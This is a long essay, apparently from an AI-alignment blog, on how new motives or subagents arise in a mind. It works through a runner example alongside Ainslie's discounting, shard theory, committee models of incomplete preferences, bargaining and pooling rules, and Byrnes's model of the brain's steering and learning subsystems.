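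A new subagent can form through practice. Sotala's example is a person who looks at their phone whenever they are bored, but would rather smile, attend to pleasant sensations in the body and let the mind wander. At first the old habit wins before the person remembers the plan, so they may spend the first few weeks just noticing the urge. Once they notice it in time, slower systems that act on predicted results can bid for the alternative. If it feels better than the phone, the learning process strengthens it. A circuit for the new response begins to send its own bids when boredom appears, and these grow stronger until they win without help from the slower systems.

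The runner's early runs would have needed the same help. In her first month she had to think about the scale to get out of the door. After a year of Tuesday runs, she puts her shoes on without thinking. A review by Redgrave and colleagues (2010), which Sotala quotes, lists conditions that favour this shift from goal-directed to habitual control, including long practice, predictable surroundings, stress, and rewards that depend only loosely on the action. The runner's results on the scale were somewhat like such rewards, since some weeks she ran three times and gained a pound.

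This helps explain why she kept running after she had lost the weight, because a strong habit can persist after its original result has lost its value. But a habit ties a practised response to a familiar cue, and much of what she does now involves neither. In September she turned down a dinner because of a race, which she had never done before, and she started eating more although years of dieting had trained her to eat less. Habit can get her to the corner on Tuesday without her representing any outcome, but she can make these changes because she represents the October race as an outcome and judges other things by their effect on it.

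Sotala suggests that imagining an action's outcome can also lead subagents to support it. If a person pictures exercise making them strong and healthy, and believes it, the subagents that care about strength and health will bid for exercise. This is a good account of how someone might start running. But it produces a subgoal rather than a new goal, because the subagents making the bids already wanted strength and health.

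### Interests that depend on reward

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes parts of the mind that can have a goal from the start. On his website, Picoeconomics, he describes a person as a population of interests, in the sense that the coal industry is an economic interest. An interest consists of the mental processes that a person has learned because they lead to a particular reward. Someone's interest in getting drunk might include planning a route home past the off-licence and preparing an excuse for the next morning. No higher faculty chooses between the interests. Ainslie's *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) contrasts this with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego weighs up the future.

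A mind therefore gains a new interest whenever it finds a new way of getting reward. This is nearly true by definition, because Ainslie defines reward as whatever makes the process before it more likely to recur, whether or not it feels good. If the runner keeps running, then something must be rewarding her for it. The theory gets most of its content from a claim about delay, called hyperbolic discounting. In its usual form, the claim is that

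V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it comes, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is the pull that the reward has now.

Ainslie reports that people will often prefer $50 in three months to $100 in two years and three months, but will not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. In both cases the larger sum comes two years later. If k is 1 per year, the smaller sum is worth more in the nearer pair (50/1.25 = 40 against 100/3.25 = 31), and the larger sum is worth more in the distant pair (50/5 = 10 against 100/7 = 14). The preference switches when the smaller sum is a year away and both are worth 25. With exponential discounting it would never switch, because each extra year of delay would reduce a sum's value by the same percentage.

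On Saturday evening, the runner's interest in fitness can therefore beat her interest in lying in, then lose to it at six on Sunday morning only because the lie-in is now immediate. An interest in distant rewards survives only if it includes ways of getting past such moments. For example, she might promise to meet a friend at the corner, or treat this Sunday as a test of what she will do on every other Sunday, which is the basis of what Ainslie calls a personal rule.

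A rule like this works because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. Suppose that the offer of $50 in three months or $100 two years later is repeated every year, and she makes one decision for five years of offers. The smaller sums are together worth about $99 to her now and the larger ones about $103, so she waits, although she would have taken the $50 if she were deciding on one offer alone. According to Ainslie, rats also choose a larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice determines the next three deliveries.

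A personal rule gives a person a new motive. Once the runner expects to keep her rule, missing one Sunday also makes her somewhat less confident about all the later ones, which gives her a reason to get up that she did not have in her first month.

The hyperbolic discount curve may partly reflect mistakes in valuing delayed payments. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments and payments with no delay, such as $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4 per cent and paid at once. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64. People undervalued sums that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, which produced the hyperbolic pattern even though no waiting was involved. Their mistakes on these problems correlated with how they valued delayed money (r = 0.34). In another group, people who were confident in their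 choices were nearly exponential discounters.

The difficulty of the arithmetic therefore seems to cause much of the curve in money experiments. That weakens the case for Ainslie's formula more than the case for reversals. Enke and colleagues found that delaying both payments equally avoids the problem, and Ainslie's pairs of offers have that form. Pigeons, which presumably don't calculate interest, also reverse their choices. They choose a small portion of food over a larger one that comes four seconds later if the small one is immediate, but switch to the larger one if it isn't.

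*It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) explains reversals differently. In its model, people discount the future consistently but ignore anything beyond the point to which they have mentally simulated it, and simulating a month takes more attention when it is about to start than when it is a year away. At six on Sunday, the runner pictures the cold but nothing after it. The paper is theoretical, but it cites an older study in which heroin addicts continued a story about a man thinking of his future. They looked ahead nine days on average, compared with 4.7 years for a matched group. If this model is right, a new long-term interest can gain strength because the person thinks further ahead, even without a rule or a friend at the corner.

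### Shards

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from the question of exactly what a reward strengthens, which neither version of discounting answers. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain then performs credit assignment, the machine-learning term for working out which earlier steps contributed to a reward. It strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and extends them to similar occasions. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

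Pope and Turner also describe how a shard might come to involve a goal. A baby learns to grab and drink any juice in front of it. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn round, finds juice and drinks it. The reward now also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind it. After many such additions, the shard has changed from a reflex into something that bids for plans the baby's model predicts will end in juice. Juice is now a represented outcome that guides what the baby does. Sotala's account of habit does not include a step like this.

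Shard theory fits the runner fairly well. Suppose that on her club's Thursday runs she sometimes overtook people, and enjoyed it more than she expected. The reward would have strengthened her tendency to speed up when she saw someone ahead, and later to choose the hilly route, where people tire. The resulting shard could bid strongly for entering a race before she had ever run one, because a race offers several hundred people to overtake, and she already enjoys overtaking. Her sister, who ran the same distance alone, would not have developed this shard.

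But one could tell an equally good story if the sisters had done the opposite. The sister would then have learned to love the solitude, and the runner would have found the club tiresome. *61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, a blog post about how agents could arise from parts that are not agents, makes a similar complaint. It asks how a complex agent switches between its subgoals, mentions the "fictitious subagents" of shard theory as one possible answer, and calls the theory "purely post-hoc if good for modeling". In other words, the theory describes a switch well once it has happened but does not predict when it will happen.

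Supporters would not accept this complaint. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, states that the theory makes several predictions about people and artificial learners, and we can certainly derive some. If the runner's wish to race grew out of Thursday evenings with the club, it should be weaker on a hotel treadmill, and it should fade if the club disbands early on. Someone who simply wanted to race would have no reason to care less in a hotel. So the complaint seems too strong about the theory as a whole, but it is fair about individual cases. To predict which sister would race, we would need a record of what each of them found rewarding and a rule for which of their thoughts got credit for the reward, and the theory doesn't supply that rule.

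ErisApprentice (2024), in a post on whether shard theory is true of humans, found a different gap in the theory. Its emphasis on context agrees with what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. For example, if the runner learned that heart disease ran in her family, exercise might within an afternoon start to matter to her on treadmills, on stairs and at work.

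### An ambition with no past reward

The runner already ran before she wanted to race, but her neighbour has never run for exercise. The neighbour watches a marathon on television one Sunday, and by Monday evening she has paid to enter next year's.

The robot could hardly do this. Its planner chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, and it has not learned to expect any from running 26 miles. Its protectors might push it towards running, but only to keep away some older fear. Habit cannot explain the neighbour's decision either, because she has had no practice. Under shard theory, the broadcast must have activated an older shard. Perhaps people once applauded her in a school play, and the cheering crowds activated a shard formed then. That is quite possible, but many other viewers must also have enjoyed applause at some time, and they did not enter.

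In Ainslie's theory, a reward need not come from outside. He argues in *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017) that people generate most of what they value in imagination. The neighbour's picture of herself crossing the finishing line can therefore reward her on Sunday afternoon, whatever she has or hasn't done before. He says people still need to do more than imagine because imagined rewards wear out when they are too easy to get. A daydream soon fades because it satisfies the appetite before the appetite has had time to grow.

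Imagined rewards last longer when they depend on events that are rare, surprising and outside the person's control. A championship match is more exciting than a friendly because championships are rare, and a win means more when it was unlikely. A marathon that takes place once a year, and that she may well fail to finish, fits these conditions well. Each week of training increases her stake in the result, so the result matters more and the next week's training becomes more worthwhile. Like the loop between goals and rewards that Molinaro and Collins described, this explains how a passion grows better than how it starts. But it allows a passion to start in someone with no history of running, and it predicts that most of Sunday's viewers will have lost interest by Tuesday. Paying the entry fee may have made the difference for her, because it gave her a stake in something she had only imagined.

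Other people can also be a source of new subagents. Ainslie thinks that our mental models of people we know, which he calls "geists", can become interests in their own right. If the neighbour joins a club, she may begin to imagine the coach's disappointment when she considers skipping a session, even on holiday. Sotala's robot can similarly develop a manager that predicts what its human overseer would disapprove of, but that manager only blocks actions. A geist can also reward her with the coach's imagined delight, and the coach may have ambitions for her that she would never have come up with herself.

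Ainslie acknowledges that many of the theory's implications remain untested and that some may be untestable, because they concern a mind predicting its own future behaviour. He describes choosing a new pursuit as a gamble whose success depends on innate properties of the person. Without a list of those properties, nobody could have used the theory on Sunday to predict that the neighbour would enter and that her husband, sitting on the same sofa, would not.

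## What happens to a person's preferences when a new subagent joins?

Suppose the runner has gained a subagent that wants to race. Her older subagents still want her to sleep, have lunch with her parents and lose weight, so what she does on Sunday depends on how all the subagents reach a decision. Alignment writers have studied several rules for making such decisions. The choice of rule matters a lot, because under one of the best-known rules a new subagent can hardly ever get a person to do anything new.

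### Decisions by unanimous agreement

Economists usually describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the agent prefers. This works only if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, discusses agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked. In the main example, someone prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. But between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have.

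A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pizzas would swap one for the other for free, and gladly if paid a penny, but someone with a gap may refuse even the paid swap, whichever pizza they started with.

A committee of two would behave the same way. One member gives any pizza with pepperoni a utility of 1 and any other pizza 0, and the other member does the same for mushrooms. The committee makes a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility. It will swap cheese for pepperoni, because the mushroom lover loses nothing, and pepperoni for a pizza with both toppings. But it won't swap between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, because one member would lose each time. Of the twelve possible swaps between the four pizzas, it accepts five.

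Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have a cycle, and might keep paying to swap one option for another forever. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is one for complete preferences and two for the pizza preferences.

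The committee can also represent preferences that depend on a person's history. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. To model this, we split "New York" into two states that look the same from outside, one for each route. Wentworth calls the difference between them hidden state. Financial markets also have hidden state, because their response to an offer depends on which traders have become rich. People's choices seem to depend similarly on their past, so Wentworth proposed that a person behaves roughly like a committee of utility maximisers.

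Some alignment writers therefore use incomplete preferences to describe how preferences form. A boy who grows up in Manchester supports United and would refuse to switch to Liverpool, but if he had grown up in Liverpool, he would have refused to switch to United. The runner's Sundays are a little like this. She won't give up a planned long run to have lunch with her parents, or cancel a promised lunch to run.

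### Would the members strike a deal?

Four years later, Wentworth changed position. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would give it better results by its own preferences. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
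|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

A deal would help both David and John. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, and their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If each gives up his veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

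The same deal would be bad for David if they started with anchovy 80 per cent of the time. His average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2, because he would often lose the anchovy he started with. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the deal, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one in four. The pair then have anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. This raises David's average from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

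A deal of this kind is possible whenever a committee prefers B to A and can't rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, and that a single utility function describes the system once it has filled them all. They acknowledge some problems with the argument, including that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the deal, and that the members need to agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution might do the planning for members that can't.

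The deal gives the pair a ranking of toppings that neither started with: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. David had put anchovy above pepperoni, and John had put mushroom above anchovy. A person could similarly acquire a new preference without gaining a new subagent. The runner, for instance, might settle on racing in the autumn and seeing her parents on the other Sundays. But a deal can only rank options that are already available, so it doesn't explain how racing became one of them.

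Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied that the veto rule causes the problem, not the incomplete preferences. Suppose the runner has agreed to meet her parents for lunch at a noisy pub. She could cancel to go on a club run, and she knows that her parents would then suggest a better restaurant on the same day, which she could accept instead of running. Under the veto rule she keeps the pub lunch, because the subagent that cares about her parents blocks the run. But if she looks ahead, she can see that cancelling would let her choose the better restaurant. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, she rejects any sequence of choices that is worse than another available sequence according to at least one of her utility functions and better according to none. She therefore rejects the pub and can choose either the run or the restaurant.

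Thornley argues that Wentworth and Lorell therefore face a dilemma. If an agent looks ahead, it can avoid dominated strategies while keeping its preference gaps, but if it doesn't, it never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan carefully and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble and apply the same rule.

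In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved a more general result for a similar rule. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks any of the rest. Agents that follow this rule avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty, if they predict their own later choices or stick to their original plan. Agents that reconsider at every step also avoid them, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

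A remaining worry was that many such choices might gradually fill the gaps, but Petersen found a limit to this. If the runner can compare runs with runs and lunches with lunches, but can't compare a run with a lunch, new options may lead her to rule out some of each. The rule will still never force her to choose between the best run and the best lunch. Wentworth objected that once she has picked a plan, she behaves as if she preferred it. Petersen replied that she might choose differently if she faced the same options again, which someone with a real preference would not do. The disagreement matters to them because Thornley hopes to build AI systems with a gap between being shut down and staying on, so that they won't try to bring about either.

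Thornley and Petersen seem to have shown that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off if it follows certain rules. Their results don't show that people follow those rules. Someone who turns down lunch without considering what her parents might suggest next is following something much closer to the veto rule.

### Adding a member

Wentworth's posts take the members of the committee as given, but the effect of a newcomer follows from the rules. Under the 2019 rule, the committee prefers B to A if

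u(B) ≥ u(A) for every member, and u(B) > u(A) for at least one.

When a new subagent joins, the committee accepts a swap only if it doesn't lower the newcomer's utility either. The newcomer can therefore block swaps that the committee used to accept, but it can't unblock a swap that an old member was blocking, because that member would still lose by it. The newcomer can create a new preference only when all the old members were indifferent between the two options.

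Suppose a dieter who dislikes every extra topping joins the pizza committee. The five swaps the committee used to accept all add toppings, so it now accepts none and keeps whatever pizza it is given. If the newcomer instead cares only about having a thin crust, and the old members don't care about crusts, the committee gains a preference for thin crusts and otherwise behaves as before. Even this outcome is impossible under the stricter 2023 rule, which requires every member to gain.

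This fits some of what happened to the runner. Once she reached her target weight, the subagent that wanted her to lose weight no longer had a reason to object if she stopped running. A new subagent that wanted to race could have vetoed stopping, and could have vetoed late dinners in September as well. But if she is in bed at six on Sunday and one of her subagents likes being in bed, the new subagent can't get her up. It also can't make her eat more unless the subagent that wants her to be thin agrees. Under unanimity, a person becomes more willing to try things when a subagent that used to object leaves, for example because a fear has faded.

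A weighted sum gives a newcomer more scope. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects any preference that all the members share, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

John and David's deal has this form. With equal weights, their utilities add up to 8 for sausage, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy, 3 for mushroom and 0 for cheese, which gives the ranking they agreed on.

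The runner now has to choose between resting and running. Her old subagents together give resting a utility of 1 and running 0, and the new subagent does the opposite. If the new subagent has weight w and the old ones have 1 − w, running has a total utility of w and resting has 1 − w. She always rests when w is below one half and always runs when it is above. Under Sotala's voting rule, by contrast, extra votes for running would gradually make it more likely.

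A compromise makes the change less abrupt. Suppose she could also go for a short run, which the old subagents value at 0.8 and the newcomer at 0.6. She then rests when w is below one quarter, goes for a short run when it is between one quarter and two thirds, and goes for a long run when it is higher. These thresholds depend on how we scale the utilities. If missing her rest mattered three times as much to the old subagents as a long run did to the newcomer, w would have to exceed three quarters before she chose a long run over resting.

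Both calculations assume a newcomer that already wants to race. The weighted sum also assumes the newcomer's weight, and when there are only two options, saying that this weight is above one half is just another way of saying that she now prefers running.

The alignment researcher Andrew Critch has described a way that weights might change, in which agents that disagree about the future stake their influence on their predictions. Each agent's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the newcomer starts with a weight of 0.1 and gives a 90 per cent chance that the runner will enjoy her next race, while her other subagents give 30 per cent. If she enjoys it, the newcomer's weight rises to 0.25. After a second enjoyable race it is 0.5, and after a third 0.75, so by then she would choose running over resting.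 This is a plausible account of how a small interest could take over a person's weekends. But a newcomer with a weight of zero would stay at zero however good its predictions were, so the rule doesn't explain how the newcomer got its initial weight.

### Bargaining over how to decide

Richard Ngo thinks weighted sums are too rigid for agents that have to live together. His 2025 example is Alice and Bob, who each value the tenth cake as much as the first. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the merged agent gives every cake to whichever of them has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could decide. They could toss a coin for the higher weight, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. An agent that maximises expected utility also can't prefer the coin toss to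 both of its results, so it can't value the toss for being fair.

One reader replied that this depends on each cake being worth as much as the last. If the value of x cakes were √x, equal weights would split ten cakes five and five, and doubling Alice's weight would give her eight. Ngo accepted the point but argued that weighted sums still do badly when the members can mislead one another or back out once they see they are losing.

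Ngo instead suggests that the members bargain over a procedure for making decisions. One such procedure is "I cut, you choose", which gives neither person a reason to cheat. Members could also vote, take turns at random, or each control one kind of decision. A procedure can deal with situations that nobody foresaw when they agreed to it. The runner's racing subagent might control what she eats, while the one that cares about her parents controls bank holidays. If her cousin then planned a wedding for a bank holiday on which she had meant to race, the subagent that cares about her parents would decide what she does. This would settle conflicts between her new goal and her older ones, but the subagents have to exist before they can bargain.

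Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* (2024) deals more directly with how goals change, describing a tension between conserving goals and systematising them. Ngo's *Value systematization* defines systematising as learning to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The runner might decide that she values both running and the garden she has been restoring for years because they let her get better at something difficult. That broader value could then lead her to take up Portuguese, which none of her old subagents wanted to do.

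This part of Ngo's theory comes closest to producing a new goal, but it leaves a lot open. "Being outdoors" also covers running and gardening, and it would lead her to sailing instead. Something has to determine which of the two she arrives at. A critic of Ngo's account also doubted whether people systematise as much as they say. In the critic's view, many self-described committed utilitarians have a verbal part that fights the others and sometimes suppresses them.

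Conserving goals is difficult because people's concepts change. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, but who later concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. They could drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. If they kept it unchanged, they would have to go on reasoning about a world they no longer believed in. Ngo expects bargaining to determine how far each goal changes. Goals that gained influence early may keep some of it, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what Ngo does.

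The theory assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves, that the agent also has a goal of systematising its goals, and that outside incentives influence the bargaining without dominating it. Ngo admits that the first assumption becomes less plausible as subagents get smaller. If the subagents can also work out which broader value would suit them and adopt it, they already have the ability to acquire new goals, which is what we wanted to explain. We would also need to explain where the goal of systematising comes from.

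In a comment on the post, Ngo credited another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, with pointing out that the idea of conserving goals had conflated respect for the interests of existing agents with an assumption that large agents grow by merging smaller ones, when they might also grow by creating new subagents. People can perhaps merge a little, if the runner's mental model of her coach counts as an agent that joins the others. But no racing subagent existed outside her beforehand, so her case looks more like creating one.

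If the existing subagents set up the new one deliberately, as a company sets up a department, they would presumably do so because it served them. The subagent that wanted weight loss might well have backed one that wanted to race, since having a race scheduled would keep her training. But racing would then be an instrumental goal, and her old subagents would have good reason to get rid of the racing subagent once she had lost the weight. Ngo's account doesn't explain why it would persist after that.

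### When can every member gain?

A newcomer will fit in more easily if everyone does better with it than without it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when this is possible. Their main interest is in artificial neural networks, but they also apply the idea to people. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. An outcome's utility for a member is the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it. To combine several members, they use logarithmic pooling:

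P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the βs are weights that add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the pooled probabilities also add up to 1. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

With only two outcomes, such as running and resting, two members who disagree can't both gain. Suppose the first member gives running a higher probability than the second does. The pooled probability lies between theirs, so it is lower than the first member's and higher than the second's. The first member therefore gains only if it favoured resting, giving running a probability below one half. The second gains only if it gave running a probability above one half. These conditions can't both hold, because the first member's probability is higher.

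With three or more outcomes, both subagents can gain. Suppose the runner's Sunday could be a run followed by lunch with her parents, a long run without the lunch, or the lunch without a run. Her racing subagent gives these probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 per cent, and the one that cares about her parents gives 80, 1 and 19. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 90, 5 and 5. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.540 to −0.509, because the pool gives most of the probability to the outcome they both like and little to the one each likes least.

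Linear pooling, which takes a simple average of the probabilities, would give 80, 10 and 10 percent, and each subagent's expected utility would fall to −0.805. Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a dictator at random, since each member gets its own way some of the time and must accept the others' choices the rest of the time. They also found sets of members that no choice of positive weights can reconcile, even with logarithmic pooling.

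Under logarithmic pooling, a new subagent's influence grows gradually with its weight. Suppose the runner ran on 20 per cent of free mornings before gaining a subagent that would have her run on 90 per cent. If the new subagent has a weight of 0.2 and the old ones share the other 0.8, she runs on about 34 per cent of mornings. At a weight of 0.4, she runs on about 51 per cent. But the old subagents keep a near-veto over any action to which they give a tiny probability. If they gave entering a race a probability of one in a million and the new subagent gave it 90 per cent, the pooled probability at equal weights would be only about 0.3 per cent.

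### A description or a mechanism?

A committee can match all of a person's choices without producing them. Lee and colleagues proved that logarithmic pooling can split any agent into as many different members as we like. We can even choose some of the members ourselves, and the pool can still match the agent exactly if we are free to design at least two others. The runner's behaviour would therefore fit a committee that included a passion for opera, as long as other members cancelled it out. Lee and colleagues say that the members need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

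Readers raised a similar worry about *Why Subagents?*. If nearly any set of preferences can count as a committee, calling a person a committee tells us very little. Wentworth replied that avoiding cycles is a serious restriction, and that evolution might favour brains that contain subagents. Changing some of the subagents in such a brain still leaves a committee that avoids cycles, whereas changing another kind of brain could easily create a cycle that makes the animal waste resources. This is a conjecture about evolution, and checking it would require looking inside the brain. In the original post, Wentworth bets that a full scan would find several optimisers negotiating with one another.

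*Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on the nature of human values, gives a reason to doubt that subagents would be easy to find. It argues that a human value is not a single piece of brain, concept or plan. For example, meeting an old friend again may bring a moment of warmth that fades without reviving the habits that made up the friendship. If the runner's love of racing is similarly spread over her habits, friends, self-image and what she notices about other people's shoes, a scan might show all of these without showing a distinct subagent.

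Hidden state makes it hard even to say that a new member has joined, because two descriptions fit every choice the runner made. She could be a committee that gained a member at some point in those two years. She could also be a committee whose members never change, if we split each of her options in two, as Wentworth split New York, so that "resting, before the club" and "resting, after the club" are different states. That committee could prefer resting before the club and running after it.

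## Can new motives be learned from a fixed set of innate rewards?

The committee models in the last section assume members that already want something. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, tries to explain where wants come from. He thinks that all human motives ultimately come from fairly simple, genetically specified circuits, and that learning builds everything else on top of them. His account involves no bargaining or voting. If he is right, the runner came to want races in much the same way that a dog comes to care about the creak of a cupboard, though the runner has a far better model of the world.

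### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps evaluate actions. An article in the magazine Asterisk about his work compares this subsystem to an untrained artificial neural network, because it starts nearly blank and can learn almost anything. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It changes little over a lifetime and runs innate reactions such as salivating, flinching and crying.

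The learning subsystem builds a model of the world by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. It also produces thoughts, which for Byrnes include memories, daydreams, plans and actions that a person is about to take. It contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of what he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps and another tears. The most important one predicts valence, which is how good or bad a thought seems when a person has it.

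The steering subsystem combines these predictions with what it registers directly, such as pain or an empty stomach, and sets the thought's actual valence. Often it adopts the predicted valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, leads to further thoughts and can trigger movement. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the learning subsystem produces another. On a wet day, the runner thinks of going out and then of the sofa. Byrnes doubts that she can fully think both thoughts at once, because each is a different pattern of activity in many of the same neurons. She has them in turn, and the one with the higher valence tends to persist.

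Neither subsystem could acquire a goal alone. The steering subsystem has no concept of a half-marathon, or even of next week. Without its signals, the learning subsystem would have a detailed model of the world but no motivation to act. Byrnes warns against treating the two as rival agents and compares them to gears in one machine. The steering subsystem might even assign a high valence to a person's thought of having surgery to alter that subsystem, because it can't recognise what the thought is about. So the model meets the requirement that no part already has the ability we want to explain.

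### From a bite of cake to an order

Byrnes's main example is his wish for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before he tried it, he might have said that it would be delicious, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When he took a bite, taste signals went to the cortex and straight to the brainstem, where innate circuits produced a much stronger reaction than predicted. This prediction error updated the Thought Assessors, so from then on the thought of himself eating prinsesstårta had a high valence.

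Byrnes explains how liking cake leads to a plan to get some by describing a series of thoughts that feel more and more real, from idly musing about the cake, through considering how to get some, to deciding to get it and lifting the fork. Throughout his life, musing about a thing has often come just before planning to get it, and planning has often come before having it. His Thought Assessors learned this general pattern in early childhood, so as soon as the cake became attractive, planning to get it became attractive too, and more attractive than daydreaming about it. Each step towards a real plan raises the valence and each step back lowers it, so he ends up phoning the bakery.

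He may have to make that call while feeling sick. A Thought Assessor then predicts that the call will lead to eating, and because he is nauseous, the steering subsystem responds to that prediction with negative valence. He might order the cake anyway because the predicted valence is high enough to outweigh this. Or a different thought might help, such as being a sensible person who plans ahead.

Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous account of the planning step. He revised his account in January 2026, after a reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake brings the idea of eating it to mind much more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, even though looking for cash is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes now leaves open which signals in the cortex distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy. He argues that some such signal exists, because people can tell the two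 apart, and that the Thought Assessors can learn to use it.

After only one bite, the cake has become a goal in the full sense. But he had to take that bite first, and his wish for cake is close to the innate reward of sweetness. Wanting to race is further from anything innate.

### How value spreads backwards

A standard rule from reinforcement learning shows how something can gain value without itself being rewarding. Byrnes thinks that the brain does something closely related. The rule is

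V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the learned value of the present situation, r is any reward that comes now, and V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves each time, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got, including what it can now expect, and what it had expected.

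Suppose that the runner laces her shoes, runs, and gets a reward of 1 when she finishes, perhaps from the relief of stopping and a hot shower. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both values start at zero. The first time, lacing her shoes leads to a run that has no value yet, so it gains nothing:

V(lacing) = 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0

V(running) = 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5

The second time, lacing leads to something that has a value:

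V(lacing) = 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

V(running) = 0.5 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0.5] = 0.75

If this continues, the value of running will approach 1 and the value of lacing will approach 0.9. She has never been rewarded while lacing her shoes, but the shoes now have some value of their own, and earlier cues can gain value from them. If her alarm clock always comes before the shoes, the alarm gains a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.1, on the third morning. Anything she does that brings her to the shoes will be reinforced in the same way, and in this sense she has come to want a cue.

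Under the same rule, such a want fades once the reward stops. If the reward disappears after the second run, the third run lowers the value of running to 0.375. The third run still raises the value of lacing, to 0.45, because that update uses the value running had beforehand. The value of lacing starts to fall only on the fourth run. Learned value therefore lasts only a short time after the reward ends. If the only reward for running had been a lower number on the scale, the runner's wish to run should have faded within months of reaching her target weight. On this model, something else must have been rewarding her runs ever since.

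The rule also learns more slowly than Byrnes's model, because value moves back only one step each time. The cake eater in his example doesn't need to order several cakes before ordering one seems attractive, because he has already learned that plans for good things are good.

### Animals that work for a signal

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews experiments on whether animals come to want a cue for itself. In the basic design, rats repeatedly see a light just before they get food. The experimenters then give them a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rats press it again and again. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

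The rats might still be hoping for food. To rule this out, a team led by Parkinson paired a cue with sugar water, then gave the rats the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. The rats now had no reason to want the sugar water, but they still pressed a lever to get the cue. They resemble the runner who would keep running even if her doctor told her that it has no effect on her weight.

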